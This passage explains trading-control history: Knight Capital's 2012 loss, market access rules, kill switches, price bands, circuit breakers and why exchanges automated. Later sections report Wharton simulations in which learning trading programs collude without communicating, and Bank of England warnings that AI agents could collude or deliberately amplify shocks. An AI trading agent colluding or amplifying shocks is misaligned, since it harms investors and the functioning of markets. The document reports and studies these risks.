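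One Knight trading group already had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses exceeded a set amount. SMARS had a price control that kept the limit price of a customer's order, and so of its child orders, within 9.5% of the best quote when the customer's order arrived. But the control did not cover opening-auction orders received before the market opened, including the 212. Even if it had, it would have helped only partly, because it did not limit how many shares SMARS could trade, and prices in most of the affected stocks moved by less than 10%.

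A simpler check would have compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. It would have blocked the sixth trade for the customer who wanted 500 shares.

### Which trades stood

The NYSE cancelled trades in only six of the 154 stocks. NPR's *Sharp Swings In Stocks Renew Concerns About Computer Trading* (2012) quotes the exchange's notice, which covered trades between 9:30 and 10:15 at prices at least 30% above or below that day's opening price. For Wizzard Software, this meant trades at $4.68 or more, according to Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Trading Malfunction Spooks Trading On New York Stock Exchange*, so a purchase by Knight at $4.67 would have stood.

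The 30% threshold was a response to the Flash Crash. On the evening of May 6, 2010, the exchanges improvised a 60% threshold for canceling trades. The SEC (2010) later approved fixed rules so that traders would know in advance which trades would stand. For stocks without a circuit breaker, exchanges would cancel trades at least 10% away from a reference price if five to 20 stocks were involved, and at least 30% away if more than 20 were. The reference price was usually the last price before the disruption.

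An error that spread across many stocks was therefore harder to reverse than the same error in a few. A 10% threshold would probably have covered some trades in the 37 stocks that moved most, but Knight would still have taken much of its loss because the average loss was about 7%.

Knight asked the SEC for an exemption to undo more of the trades, and the agency refused, the Lincoln Daily News (2012) reported. Thomas Joyce, Knight's chief executive, said he respected the decision but would have liked more flexibility, because "by any definition this was an error". About ten years earlier, officials had agreed to void trades after Knight mistakenly sold a million of its own shares, according to a summary of a Bloomberg report, *Knight's $440 Million Loss Sealed By New Rules* (2012).

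Schapiro defended the refusal in *Schapiro*, an article in the trade publication Financial Planning, saying there was no good reason to "socialize the losses from their technology mistakes". I think most investors who had traded with Knight would agree.

Those investors had done nothing wrong, and many had presumably traded again since, so cancelling their trades would have moved part of Knight's loss onto them. The firm at fault had to bear the loss, as under the stock exchange's old rules for careless members, and Knight could barely afford it.

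### The rescue and the sale to Getco

Knight sold the unwanted positions quickly. Goldman Sachs agreed to buy the shares Knight had accumulated, at a discount, according to Silver-Greenberg and colleagues.

Knight's shareholders' equity had been $1.46 billion at the end of 2011, about three times the loss. But a broker also needs customers to send it orders and lenders to finance its positions every day. Knight Capital Group (2012) said in a notice that customers and trading partners had lost confidence in it and that a shortage of cash threatened its ability to keep operating. Its shares fell 32% on Wednesday and another 63% on Thursday, to $2.58.

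Over the weekend Knight turned down a $500 million loan from Citadel, a competitor, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. On Monday, August 6, it instead raised $400 million from a group led by the investment bank Jefferies. The group included TD Ameritrade, a Knight customer, and the high-frequency trading firm Getco. The investors received preferred shares convertible into about 267 million ordinary shares at roughly $1.50 each, a 73% stake, HousingWire reported. Knight received $359.5 million after fees.

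The conversion price was so low that Knight's 2012 accounts include a $373 million charge to ordinary shareholders, on top of the trading loss. Knight also wrote down the value of its businesses by $143 million.

In December 2012 Knight agreed to merge with Getco, and the two firms became KCG Holdings on July 1, 2013. For each Knight share, shareholders could choose $3.75 in cash or a third of a KCG share, according to Mondo Visione (2013). Knight's shares had traded at about $10 the day before the failure. The trading firm Virtu bought KCG in July 2017 for $20 a share, which made a third of a share worth $6.67.

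### The penalty and an earlier error

In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what it had lost on the trades, and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) said this was the first case under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to the market.

Knight had reviewed its controls when the rule took effect in July 2011 and concluded that it complied. In that review, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or whether PMON could stop an order.

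Three months later, in October 2011, Knight tested its disaster recovery systems over a weekend. One of its market-making desks kept using the test data afterward and sent out quotes based on it on Monday morning. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million, about as much as it would lose every 44 seconds during the August 2012 failure.

Knight responded by restricting the system to market hours, making it stop quoting after a trade, and adding a check of the test data to its disaster recovery checklist. These were sensible precautions against the same mistake, but they did nothing about faulty orders from other systems. A firm-wide limit on positions would have applied no matter which program failed.

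Knight's written description of its controls also left out the desk that made the mistake. Knight added the desk in July 2012, the same month the technician missed the eighth server.

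## Controls that act at machine speed

A person who spends five seconds on each order can check about 4,700 in a trading day. A firm that sends a million orders a day would need more than 200 such people, and many of the prices they approved would be out of date before the orders reached an exchange. People therefore set limits in advance, and software checks orders against them.

| Where the control sits | What it watches | What it does |
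|---|---|---|
| Before an order leaves the broker | The order's size and price, and the customer's total exposure | Rejects the order |
| Inside the trading firm | A program's positions, losses or number of messages | Cancels waiting orders and blocks new ones |
| At the exchange | One stock's price compared with its recent average | Blocks trades outside a band, then pauses trading for five minutes |
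| Across the market | The S&P 500 compared with the previous day's close | Halts all US stocks for 15 minutes or for the rest of the day |

### Limits before the order leaves

The SEC adopted the market access rule in November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash. The rule ended some brokers' practice of letting fast-trading customers send orders to exchanges under the broker's name without any checks by the broker. A broker must now reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit, as well as orders that look like duplicates or whose price or size looks wrong. The broker has to control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

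The rule sets no numerical limits. This is reasonable, because a limit that suits a pension fund's broker would be far too high for a small firm, but it also lets a broker set limits so high that they never stop anything.

Suppose a broker limits a customer to 10,000 shares per order, prices within 5% of the last trade, and $50 million of total exposure. The customer's program wants to buy 500 shares of a $20 stock. If someone types three extra zeros in the quantity, the size limit rejects the order. If someone enters the price as $200, the price limit rejects it. But if the program gets stuck and keeps buying 500 shares at $20, every order passes both checks. Each order adds $10,000 to the customer's exposure, so the exposure limit stops the program after 5,000 orders. At 100 orders a second, that takes 50 seconds.

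The European Union's rules are more specific. Its main law on financial markets, known as MiFID II, has applied since January 2018. A firm that trades by algorithm must have price collars, a maximum value and volume for each order, and a maximum number of messages. It also needs a throttle on repeated trades, which Knight's router lacked. Once a strategy has traded a set number of times, the throttle switches it off until a designated employee switches it back on.

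Firms must also test algorithms away from the live market, introduce them with cautious limits, and review their systems every year. They have to tell their national regulator that they trade by algorithm. Under the EU's numerical test for high-frequency trading, an average of just two messages a second in one security, or four across all securities on a trading venue, counts as a high message rate.

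In Europe, a firm whose algorithm makes markets must sign an agreement with the venue to quote for at least half of the trading day. This requirement resembles the duty that kept more Nasdaq dealers in the market after 1988. But the European duty lapses in exceptional circumstances, including extreme volatility, when investors most need firms to keep quoting.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader entered 58 million as the number of units instead of the value, which created a basket worth $444 billion, more than 7,000 times the intended amount.

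According to British regulators' 2024 penalty notices, Citigroup's controls included hard blocks, which reject an order, and soft blocks, which show a warning that the trader can dismiss. The hard blocks stopped $255 billion of the basket. The soft blocks produced a pop-up listing 711 warnings, but the trader could see only the first 18 lines without scrolling. The trader dismissed all the warnings, and the remaining $189 billion went to an execution algorithm that was supposed to sell it over the rest of the day.

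The algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader noticed and cancelled the order. Sweden's main stock index briefly fell about 8%. Citigroup lost about $48 million on the trades, and the regulators fined it £61.6 million.

The hard blocks prevented more than half of the sale, but no block covered the whole basket. Even a $1 billion cap would have rejected all of it, while still allowing an order 17 times the size the trader wanted. The warnings failed because the person who had made the mistake had to recognize it from a long list that was easy to dismiss.

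The trader eventually stopped the sale, and had time to do so because the algorithm was spreading the order over the day. By then it had sold less than 1% of what the blocks let through. Human intervention would have helped much less if the program had been trading as fast as it could.

### Kill switches

A kill switch cancels a program's unfilled orders and stops it from sending more. The EU requires every algorithmic trading firm to have one that can immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders. The firm's compliance staff must be able to use the switch or be in direct contact at all times with someone who can. American rules are less explicit, although the market access rule requires controls that can block orders. Many exchanges also offer brokers a kill switch that operates at the exchange.

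European firms must also monitor their trading in real time, with alerts that appear within five seconds of the event. At Knight's average rate, a firm would accumulate about $12 million of unwanted stock in five seconds. If someone took another minute to understand the alert and press the switch, the total would be about $160 million. An automatic limit that trips the switch is therefore safer than an alert alone.

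But a kill switch can't undo trades. A market maker may have just bought shares in New York and be about to sell futures in Chicago to offset the risk. If the switch stops trading after the first trade, the firm is left owning shares in a market that may be falling. Employees who know this may hesitate to press it, particularly when they aren't sure anything is wrong. A firm can limit the problem by deciding in advance who may use the switch and how to reduce the positions it leaves behind.

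### Price bands for single stocks

After the Flash Crash, from June 2010, US exchanges halted trading in a large stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. A single mistaken trade at a price far from the market's could trigger the halt. The limit up-limit down plan, which began in April 2013 and which the SEC made permanent in 2019, instead prevents such trades.

The plan sets an upper and a lower band around a reference price, normally the average price of trades over the past five minutes. The reference price changes only when the new average differs from it by at least 1%. The widths are:

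| Reference price | Stocks in the S&P 500 or Russell 1000, and many exchange-traded funds | Other stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 75% or 15 cents, whichever is less | 75% or 15 cents, whichever is less |

From 3:35 to 4:00 p.m., the bands are twice as wide for the larger stocks and for other stocks priced at $3 or less.

If a stock in the S&P 500 has a reference price of $40.00 at 11:00 a.m., its bands are $38.00 and $42.00. Suppose a huge sell order fills every bid down to $38.00. No trade can happen below that price, so the remaining shares wait on offer at $38.00. If buyers take them within 15 seconds, trading continues. If not, the exchange that lists the stock pauses trading everywhere for five minutes and then holds an auction to reopen it.

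Suppose buyers have by then decided the drop was a mistake, and the auction price is $39.20. This becomes the new reference price, and the bands move to $37.24 and $41.16. A customer with a stop-loss order at $36 keeps his shares, because the order never becomes active. In 2010 the same order could have sold 200 shares for a total of $2.

If there really is bad news, the auction might reopen the stock at $37.00, with a lower band of $35.15. The price could then fall to $36 and turn the stop-loss order into a market order. But the customer would receive at least $35.15 a share, or $7,030, unless there were too few buyers and another pause followed.

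Price bands limit how fast a price can fall, but not how far. A stock that falls by 1% a minute loses almost 10% in ten minutes, yet with steady trading it never reaches a 5% band because the reference price falls too. Bands also do little to stop a program that makes many slightly bad trades, as Knight's did in 2012.

#### More than 1,200 pauses in a morning

The bands had their hardest test on August 24, 2015. After a sharp fall in Chinese shares, the Dow dropped almost 1,100 points within minutes of the opening. SEC staff counted 1,278 trading pauses that day in 471 stocks and exchange-traded products, an average of nearly three each.

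Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds. Market makers price these funds from the prices of the stocks the funds own, but many NYSE stocks opened late, and some that had opened were paused. Market makers who didn't know what a fund was worth quoted very low prices or none at all. One fund that held equal amounts of every S&P 500 stock briefly fell by more than 40%, far more than the stocks it held.

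The rules for reopening made this worse. They kept a fund's reopening price close to its last price, even when the last price was much too low. The fund's price could therefore recover only in steps, and it often hit the upper band on the way up, which paused trading again. By the end of 2017, exchanges had changed the procedure. If buyers and sellers can't agree on a price within the permitted range, the listing exchange now extends the pause by five minutes and widens the range. Other venues wait until it has reopened the stock.

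Each pause on August 24 followed the rules and might have been sensible for a single stock. But the designers had paid too little attention to what would happen when hundreds of related securities paused at different times.

The bands also depend on software, which can fail. On June 3, 2024, a fault in the system that publishes them affected about 40 stocks. Class A shares of Berkshire Hathaway, which had closed at more than $600,000, traded at $185.10. The NYSE cancelled the mistaken trades.

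### Market-wide circuit breakers

The Brady report recommended circuit breakers after the 1987 crash, and the NYSE introduced them in October 1988. At first, a 250-point fall in the Dow stopped trading for an hour, and a 400-point fall stopped it for two. As the Dow rose, the same point falls represented smaller percentage drops. On October 27, 1997, when the limits were 350 and 550 points, a 7.2% fall triggered both and ended trading early. Exchanges switched to percentage limits the next year, but the lowest, 10%, was too high to stop trading in the Flash Crash.

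The present version dates from 2013 and became permanent in 2022. It compares the S&P 500 with its closing level on the previous day:

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. | Level, if the index closed at 7,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt | 6,510 |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt | 6,090 |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day | 5,600 |

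The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day. Stock index futures stop trading at the same levels, which avoids a repeat of 1987, when the Chicago and New York markets stopped and started at different times.

#### Trading at night

The stock-market halts and price bands were designed for the regular session, from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. Outside those hours, the market access rule still applies, but investors depend more on brokers' own limits and any price limits set by the trading venue. Futures have traded overnight for decades, and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange limits how far the prices of its stock index contracts can move overnight. It widened this limit from 5% to 7% in October 2020, after prices repeatedly hit the 5% limit that March.

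Overnight stock trading is becoming more important. In November 2024 the SEC approved a new exchange, 24X, that planned to trade for 23 hours each weekday, but the overnight session could not start until the shared price feeds were ready. Nasdaq and the NYSE's Arca exchange also announced plans for much longer trading days. Fewer people trade at night, so order books are thinner and a large order moves the price further.

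The existing night market has also had too little capacity. On August 5, 2024, during a steep fall in Asian shares, the overnight venue Blue Ocean received more orders than it could handle and stopped trading. South Korean brokers had to cancel customers' trades. A price limit would not have solved the capacity problem, which DOT also had in 1987.

#### Four halts in March 2020

At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, the S&P 500 fell by 7% and triggered a halt on four days:

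| Date | Time of the halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| March 9, 2020 | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| March 18 | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

The halts worked as designed. Trading stopped everywhere and resumed 15 minutes later, and the index's fall never reached 13%. The halts did not end the selling, since on three of the four days the market closed below the level at which trading had stopped. They gave traders time to find cash, correct orders and look for buyers, but they were not meant to change what investors thought about the pandemic. Four days are too few to tell whether prices would have fallen further without the halts.

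The March 16 halt came about a second after the opening, before many stocks had traded. A pause is probably less useful then, because investors have had all night to think and mostly need to find out what others will pay.

#### China's four-day experiment

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on January 4, 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended it for the day.

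The index hit both limits on the first day. After the 15-minute halt, its loss grew from 5% to 7% in about six minutes. On January 7 it hit both limits again within half an hour of the opening, and the loss took about two minutes to grow from 5% to 7%. The regulator suspended the system that evening, after four trading days.

The most likely reason for the rush is that sellers fear being locked in. Someone who needs to sell today and sees the market down 5.5% knows that a further fall of 1.5 points will stop him from selling until tomorrow, so he sells now. Everyone else in his position does the same, and their orders push the market down to the level that closes it.

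### Does a halt attract prices?

Economists call this the magnet effect. In 1994 Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a model how a circuit breaker can make traders place their orders earlier, which increases volatility and the chance of a halt. More recently, Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing found a similar effect in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. In their model, investors become less willing to hold stocks as a halt approaches because they won't be able to trade during it, so prices fall and become more volatile.

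It is much harder to show this in real markets. A price that is falling quickly will get close to a limit whether or not the limit attracts it. Researchers have to estimate what the price would have done otherwise, and they have reached different results:

- In Taiwan, where daily limits stopped prices from moving more than 7%, David Cho and colleagues (2003) found that prices accelerated toward the upper limit. The evidence for the lower limit was weaker.
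- Michael Goldstein and Kenneth Kavajecz (2004) studied the NYSE on October 27, 1997, and found signs that traders hurried to trade before the second halt.
- In Spain, where reaching a limit led to a short auction, David Abad and Roberto Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect.
- An industry group that reviewed the four American halts of March 2020 also found no significant effect.

The American result is weaker than it looks, because three of the halts came within about five minutes of the opening, which left little time for a magnet effect to develop. Still, the findings fit a plausible pattern. Traders have good reason to rush if a halt may last until the next day, but little reason if it ends in an auction a few minutes later. China's rules combined the worst features, closing the market for the rest of the day once the index moved just two percentage points beyond the first halt. In the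 United States, the gap between the 7% and 13% limits is three times as wide, and only a 20% fall ends the day's trading.

### What limits on each firm can't catch

Suppose 40 firms each have a limit of $100 million, and a fall in prices leads each firm's program to sell $80 million of futures. Every order has a sensible size and price, and every firm stays below its limit, but together they sell $3.2 billion, more than all the bids waiting in the E-Mini just before the Flash Crash.

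No broker can see this problem, because each one sees only its own customers. A lower limit for each firm would reduce the total but also stop a lot of harmless trading on ordinary days.

The market-wide controls may not detect the problem either. In August 2007, several investment funds that chose stocks by computer lost large amounts within a few days. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo (2007) reconstructed the episode with a simple strategy of buying recent losers and selling recent winners short. It lost about 6.9% from August 7 to 9, then made back 5.9% on August 10. They attribute the losses to one or more large funds selling out of similar positions in a hurry, which caused losses that led other funds to sell too. The S&P 500 rose on August 7 and 8 because the funds were selling some stocks and buying others, so a circuit breaker tied to the index would not have been triggered.

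#### Programs that learn to collude

The firms in these examples at least meant to trade independently. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein of the Wharton School, with Yan Ji, asked whether trading programs might learn to cooperate without anyone telling them to. They built a simulated market in which a few speculators know what an asset is worth and trade alongside people who trade for unrelated reasons, investors who buy more when the price is low, and a market maker who sets the price.

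Each speculator is a program that learns by a method called Q-learning. It keeps a table of estimates, Q, of how much profit each size of order will bring in each situation. After every trade it updates the relevant estimate:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + ρ × best Q in the next situation)

α is the learning rate, which determines how much weight the latest result receives. ρ discounts future profits. The programs can't communicate, and their only goal is their own profit.

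If the speculators compete, each trades heavily on its information, and the price moves close to the asset's true value. They would earn more as a group if they all traded less. Dou and colleagues found that the programs learned to trade less in two different ways.

One way trading programs can collude resembles a human cartel. When other trading isn't too noisy, a program can infer from the price whether a rival has traded too aggressively. The programs learn to hold back as long as the price stays in the expected range and to trade aggressively for a while if it doesn't. The risk of setting off this price war keeps them all trading cautiously.

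The other route, which the researchers call artificial stupidity, needs no such strategy. Suppose a program estimates that a large order earns $10 and a small one $8, α is 0.1, and future profits are ignored for simplicity. The program places a large order and loses $20 by bad luck. Its estimate drops to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20), or $7, so it switches to small orders. It may then never try a large one again and never find out that $7 was too low. If it had instead made $40 by luck, the estimate would have risen to $13, the program would have kept placing large orders, and later results would have corrected the mistake. Underestimates therefore tend to last longer than overestimates. When all the programs learn this way, they all become too cautious, and they all profit from it.

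In both cases, the market became less liquid and prices reflected less of what the speculators knew. Order limits would not help, because the programs cause the harm by trading too little. A regulator looking for an agreement between the firms would not find one.

These are simulations with a handful of programs and a simple learning method, and the programs train for far longer than would be practical for a real firm in a live market. A new competitor might also disrupt the collusion in a real market. The study shows that collusion without communication is possible, but it doesn't measure how common it is.

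Dou and Goldstein have since studied programs that plan ahead. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, as portfolio insurers did in 1987.

### The Bank of England and AI agents

Jonathan Hall is an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system. In October 2025, he told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. He mentioned herding and closer links between important markets such as government bonds as possible future risks. If the Bank became concerned, it would usually speak to the firms involved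 before going to regulators.

There is a good case for this view. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said on June 30, 2026 that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research (*Agents of change*, Breeden 2026). A survey cited by Seers (2026) found that 52% of finance firms were already using AI agents, but that figure covers many uses besides trading. Price bands and capital limits also apply to orders from AI. AI might even reduce herding if it improves risk management and gives investors more individual strategies, according to a Bank paper summarised in PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading*.

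Most of this reassurance depends on how firms use AI now, and the Bank expects that to change. The Bank of England told the Treasury Committee in an April 2026 letter that risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", as firms deployed more advanced AI. The Financial Policy Committee had asked for further work on AI agents in payments and financial markets. In the letter, the Bank also rejected the Treasury Committee's charge that it was taking a wait-and-see approach, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

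Hall worries that trading programs could learn to make a shock worse, not just that they might happen to act alike. *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) had already discussed how firms' AI models could threaten financial stability, focusing on what he called deep trading agents, which work semi-independently and which their owners only partly understand. "Neural networks could learn the value of actively amplifying an external shock", he said (Reuters, 2024). For example, a program rewarded only for profit might learn that selling into a falling market is profitable when other programs are bound to follow.

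Hall returned to the subject on November 11, 2026, in *Principals and Agents*, a talk at a workshop on quantitative finance published among the Bank of England's *Speeches*. He warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. His testimony the year before concerned the risk at that time, so the warning does not contradict it. The Wharton simulations provide some support for the warning about collusion.

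Two weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) noted that AI agents had become more sophisticated since July, and that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to align and control them, both individually and in groups. Its summary links these developments mainly to cyber attacks and operational failures. On trading, Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information.

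The report's best example of firms acting alike comes from hedge funds rather than AI agents. Many hedge funds use borrowed money to follow similar strategies in government bonds, and market contacts told the Bank that funds cutting these positions had contributed to a rise in French bond yields. The cuts had little effect on British government bonds, and the report judged the UK financial system resilient. Similar strategies can therefore strain one market without bringing down the rest, though the Bank warns that a severe shock could do more damage.

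Breeden wants to learn how agents behave together before they trade on a large scale. The Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank on experimental simulations that test which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Breeden suggests this work could also explore whether agents' goals should include public policy objectives, and whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a meltdown.

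A switch that stopped only AI agents would be harder to design than a price band. Its operator would have to identify which orders came from agents, which would be difficult if a firm used an agent for part of a decision and an ordinary algorithm for the rest. The switch would also remove the agents that were buying, much as firms' own pauses removed buyers in the Flash Crash. Stopping all trading would avoid both problems, but traders who expected a long halt would have a reason to sell before it began.

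Breeden also doubts that a person can realistically approve everything an agent does, and thinks firms may need better ways to govern agents and decide who is accountable for them. In stock markets, people stopped approving individual orders long ago. An agent that devises its own strategy would also take over a choice that people still made in 1987, 2010 and 2012, and a limit on order size doesn't check whether the strategy is good.

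## Did speed and volume decide what was automated first?

The usual explanation for automated trading is that clerks, specialists and dealers could no longer handle the flood of orders. If so, machines should have reached the busiest markets first. Other explanations imply a different order:

| Explanation | What machines should have taken over first |
|---|---|
| Speed and volume | The busiest markets and the most hurried decisions |
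| Low stakes | The smallest orders |
| Ownership and regulation | Markets with no floor traders to protect; busy floors only under pressure from rivals or regulators |
| Cost | Jobs in which a program saves the most in wages and fees |
| Feedback | Decisions whose results are quick to measure |

### The busiest floors held out longest

Volume clearly mattered inside existing markets, where people automated to speed up work that had fallen behind. The backlog of 1968 persuaded Bill Lupien to automate odd lots, a surge of orders in 1982 led Nasdaq to build SOES, and by 2002 the NYSE's clerks could barely type quotes fast enough. Dealers had another reason to automate because stale quotes cost them money. Volume is a much weaker explanation for which exchanges first let computers match buyers with sellers.

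Michael Gorham, a finance professor who once ran market oversight at the CFTC, dates the change in *The long, promising evolution of screen-based trading* (Focus, 2011). These were the first ten derivatives exchanges, which trade futures and options, to become fully electronic:

| Exchange | Fully electronic | New or existing |
|---|---|---|
| Intex, Bermuda | October 1984 | New |
| New Zealand Futures Exchange | January 1985 | New |
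| OM, Sweden | June 1985 | New |
| Tokyo Grain Exchange | April 1988 | Existing |
| SOFFEX, Switzerland | June 1988 | New |
| DTB, Germany | January 1990 | New |
| Australian Stock Exchange's derivatives market | 1990 | New; partly electronic from 1987 |
| SAFEX, South Africa | August 1990 | New |
| Tokyo Commodity Exchange | April 1991 | Existing |
| Zhengzhou Commodity Exchange, China | May 1993 | New |

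The big futures floors of Chicago, New York and London are missing even from the first 20, a list that runs to July 1999.

The founders of the early electronic exchanges were solving problems other than a backlog of trades. Eugene Grummer, a retired futures broker, started Intex because he was tired of what he saw as abuses on the American trading floors. In New Zealand, seven wool traders in four towns each wanted the new exchange in his own town, so they settled the argument by creating a screen-based market. In its early years, 200 contracts was a big day. The German banks behind DTB, spread over five cities, had the same dispute and also chose a screen-based market.

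Stock exchanges tended to automate their less active stocks first. Toronto's 1977 system handled only inactive stocks, and the exchange took another 20 years to become fully electronic. Tokyo's 1982 system handled the smaller, newer companies in its Second Section. In 1988 about 98% of Tokyo's share volume was in the First Section, where Ruder and Adkins say trading still took place on the floor.

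The NYSE's first electronic market was in corporate bonds, which traded slowly. Before the Automated Bond System opened in 1977, a bond trade took nine steps, and clerks could spend an hour searching filing cabinets for a match. The computer was useful because buyers and sellers were hard to find, not because volume was high.

Computers in the 1970s may have been unable to handle a busy market, and DOT's overload in the 1987 crash shows that capacity was still a problem then. But capacity is a weak explanation for keeping trading floors after 1998, when DTB electronically traded more than 140 million futures contracts on German government bonds, over half a million a day. The New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX), the main American market for oil futures, was still setting up new trading floors in Dublin and London in 2005 and 2006.

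Speed helps explain why people didn't return to these jobs after machines took over, but it explains much less about why people first gave them up. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who has interviewed hundreds of traders, wrote in *Be grateful for drizzle* (London Review of Books, 2014) that trading shares on changes in the E-Mini's order book was "now too fast for human players". A person can't compete for a price that lasts 7 milliseconds, but prices lasted that briefly only because machines were already competing for them.

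### Small orders first, but not small totals

The size of the first automated orders fits the stakes-first principle well. SCOREX started with orders of up to 99 shares. The Chicago Board Options Exchange began filling orders automatically in 1985, but only for up to 20 contracts in index options and 10 in options on single stocks. By 1989, according to Ruder and Adkins, American markets had largely automated small orders in stocks and options, while people still negotiated large ones face to face or by telephone.

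The exchanges had a different reason for automating in this order, however. Ruder and Adkins explain that dealers would not guarantee a price for a large quantity because they feared being caught with a stale quote. On 100,000 shares, a quote that is off by 25 cents costs the dealer $25,000. London's dealers displayed quotes for as many as 100,000 shares when they moved to screens in 1986, but later cut the sizes sharply. The limits on order size mainly protected the dealer, though they also capped what a customer could lose on one order.

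In 1989 Ruder and Adkins thought markets were unlikely to become fully automated unless someone solved this problem of size. Execution algorithms later got around it by splitting large orders into small ones. A million shares sold in pieces of 100 become 10,000 orders, each about as harmless as Lupien's odd lots, but together they still add up to a million shares. Any rule that automates small orders first will soon automate large ones too, unless it also limits how many small orders one customer can send.

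The NYSE built DOT for small orders, but in 1982 it adapted the system so that a trader could send orders in many stocks at once. If a customer spreads $100 million over 500 stocks, the average order is $200,000. On October 19, 1987, one client sent thirteen baskets of roughly $100 million each by early afternoon, all under one selling rule. At Knight Capital in 2012, the same fault affected 212 small orders. Both cases look like automating low-stakes decisions first if each order is judged separately, but close to the opposite if the orders are added up.

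After the 1987 crash, the NYSE began to treat basket orders as a group. DOT gave small customers' orders priority if the Dow moved 25 points, and held basket orders back for five minutes if it moved about 75. These limits on the total were sensible, but they came 12 years after DOT opened and six years after the exchange first allowed basket orders.

### Floor members protected their income

The order of automation followed who stood to lose money more closely than it followed trading volume. Most of the old exchanges, like the NYSE, belonged to members who earned their living on the floor. Gorham observes that these members welcomed machines that brought in orders or reported prices, but resisted automating the trading itself.

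The interests of people who worked on the trading floor explain much of what volume cannot. A new exchange had no floor members to object to automation. An inactive stock earned floor traders little, so they lost little by giving it up. The NYSE's bond computer could suggest a match, but the trade became binding only after the brokers approved it on paper. In Tokyo, order clerks matched many computerised orders by hand, which Gorham describes as a way to preserve jobs.

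Futures exchanges confined their first electronic systems to hours when the trading floor was closed. The leaders of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange sought members' support for its system, Globex, by promising that it would never open during the day unless the members voted for it, and that members would receive 70% of its profits. The members approved the plan by a landslide in 1987, and Globex opened in June 1992.

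Members also fought electronic rivals. Chicago's exchanges hinted that brokers who sent business to Intex could lose their best booths on the floor. Intex traded 142 gold contracts on its first day and never exceeded that in a day. Gorham considers the exchanges' pressure the biggest reason Intex failed, but Intex also opened late, had sold fewer than half its memberships, and started with gold during a long fall in the gold price.

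Trading floors usually gave way to electronic trading when they were about to lose their business, or already had. The London futures exchange LIFFE started trading German government bond futures in 1988, and DTB, an electronic exchange in Germany, copied the contract in 1990. LIFFE kept about two-thirds of the trading for years. Then DTB placed terminals in the United States, cut its fees and gave foreign traders free equipment. By the end of 1998, LIFFE had lost almost all of this business. NYMEX fared better. In 2006, an electronic rival took 30% of the market in its main oil contract within months, and NYMEX quickly arranged to use the electronic trading platform Globex.

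Struggling exchanges had less to lose by automating. The Cincinnati Stock Exchange, whose membership values were falling, began experimenting with an electronic system in 1976 and had closed its floor by 1980. According to Gorham, resistance in New York grew as Cincinnati's share of trading approached 5%, and Cincinnati was the only American exchange among the first 20 stock exchanges to become fully electronic.

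Regulators both helped and hindered automation. Intex's founders had wanted to open in the United States, but talks with the CFTC's staff convinced them that objections from the big floor exchanges would delay approval. In 1996 the CFTC let DTB install terminals in the United States. The SEC asked for comments on a single national order book in 1976 and urged the exchanges to plan one in 1978, but dropped the idea when they resisted. According to the Mondo Visione account, the NYSE spent millions of dollars lobbying against the electronic market that Congress had called for in 1975.

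Later rules did more to change the market. Beunza and Lubin's *Where do electronic markets come from* studies the origins of Regulation ATS, the SEC's 1998 rules for private electronic trading venues, and how those rules helped produce the interconnected exchanges on which high-frequency trading depends. In 2005, Regulation NMS finally made a slow trading floor a serious handicap.

For *Material Signals*, MacKenzie interviewed 194 people in the markets, 54 of them high-frequency traders, about the data that trading programs react to. He found that three of the most important kinds of signal depend on features of American share trading that came out of past conflicts. If those conflicts had ended differently, fast programs might have had much less to react to.

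Member ownership explains why exchanges delayed automation better than it explains why they automated. About 80% of the 85 stock exchanges that became fully electronic between 1980 and 2007 were existing ones, so their members eventually agreed or were overruled. Members' interests also don't explain why customers stayed at LIFFE for eight years. Traders prefer to go where other traders already are, which protects a busy floor even from a cheaper rival.

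### Cost and quick feedback

Cost helped DTB win, but it is a poor predictor of which exchanges automated first. Busy floors employ the most people, so if cost had decided the order, Chicago would have automated long before New Zealand. Cost better explains why new exchanges automated, since they could avoid the expense of building a floor.

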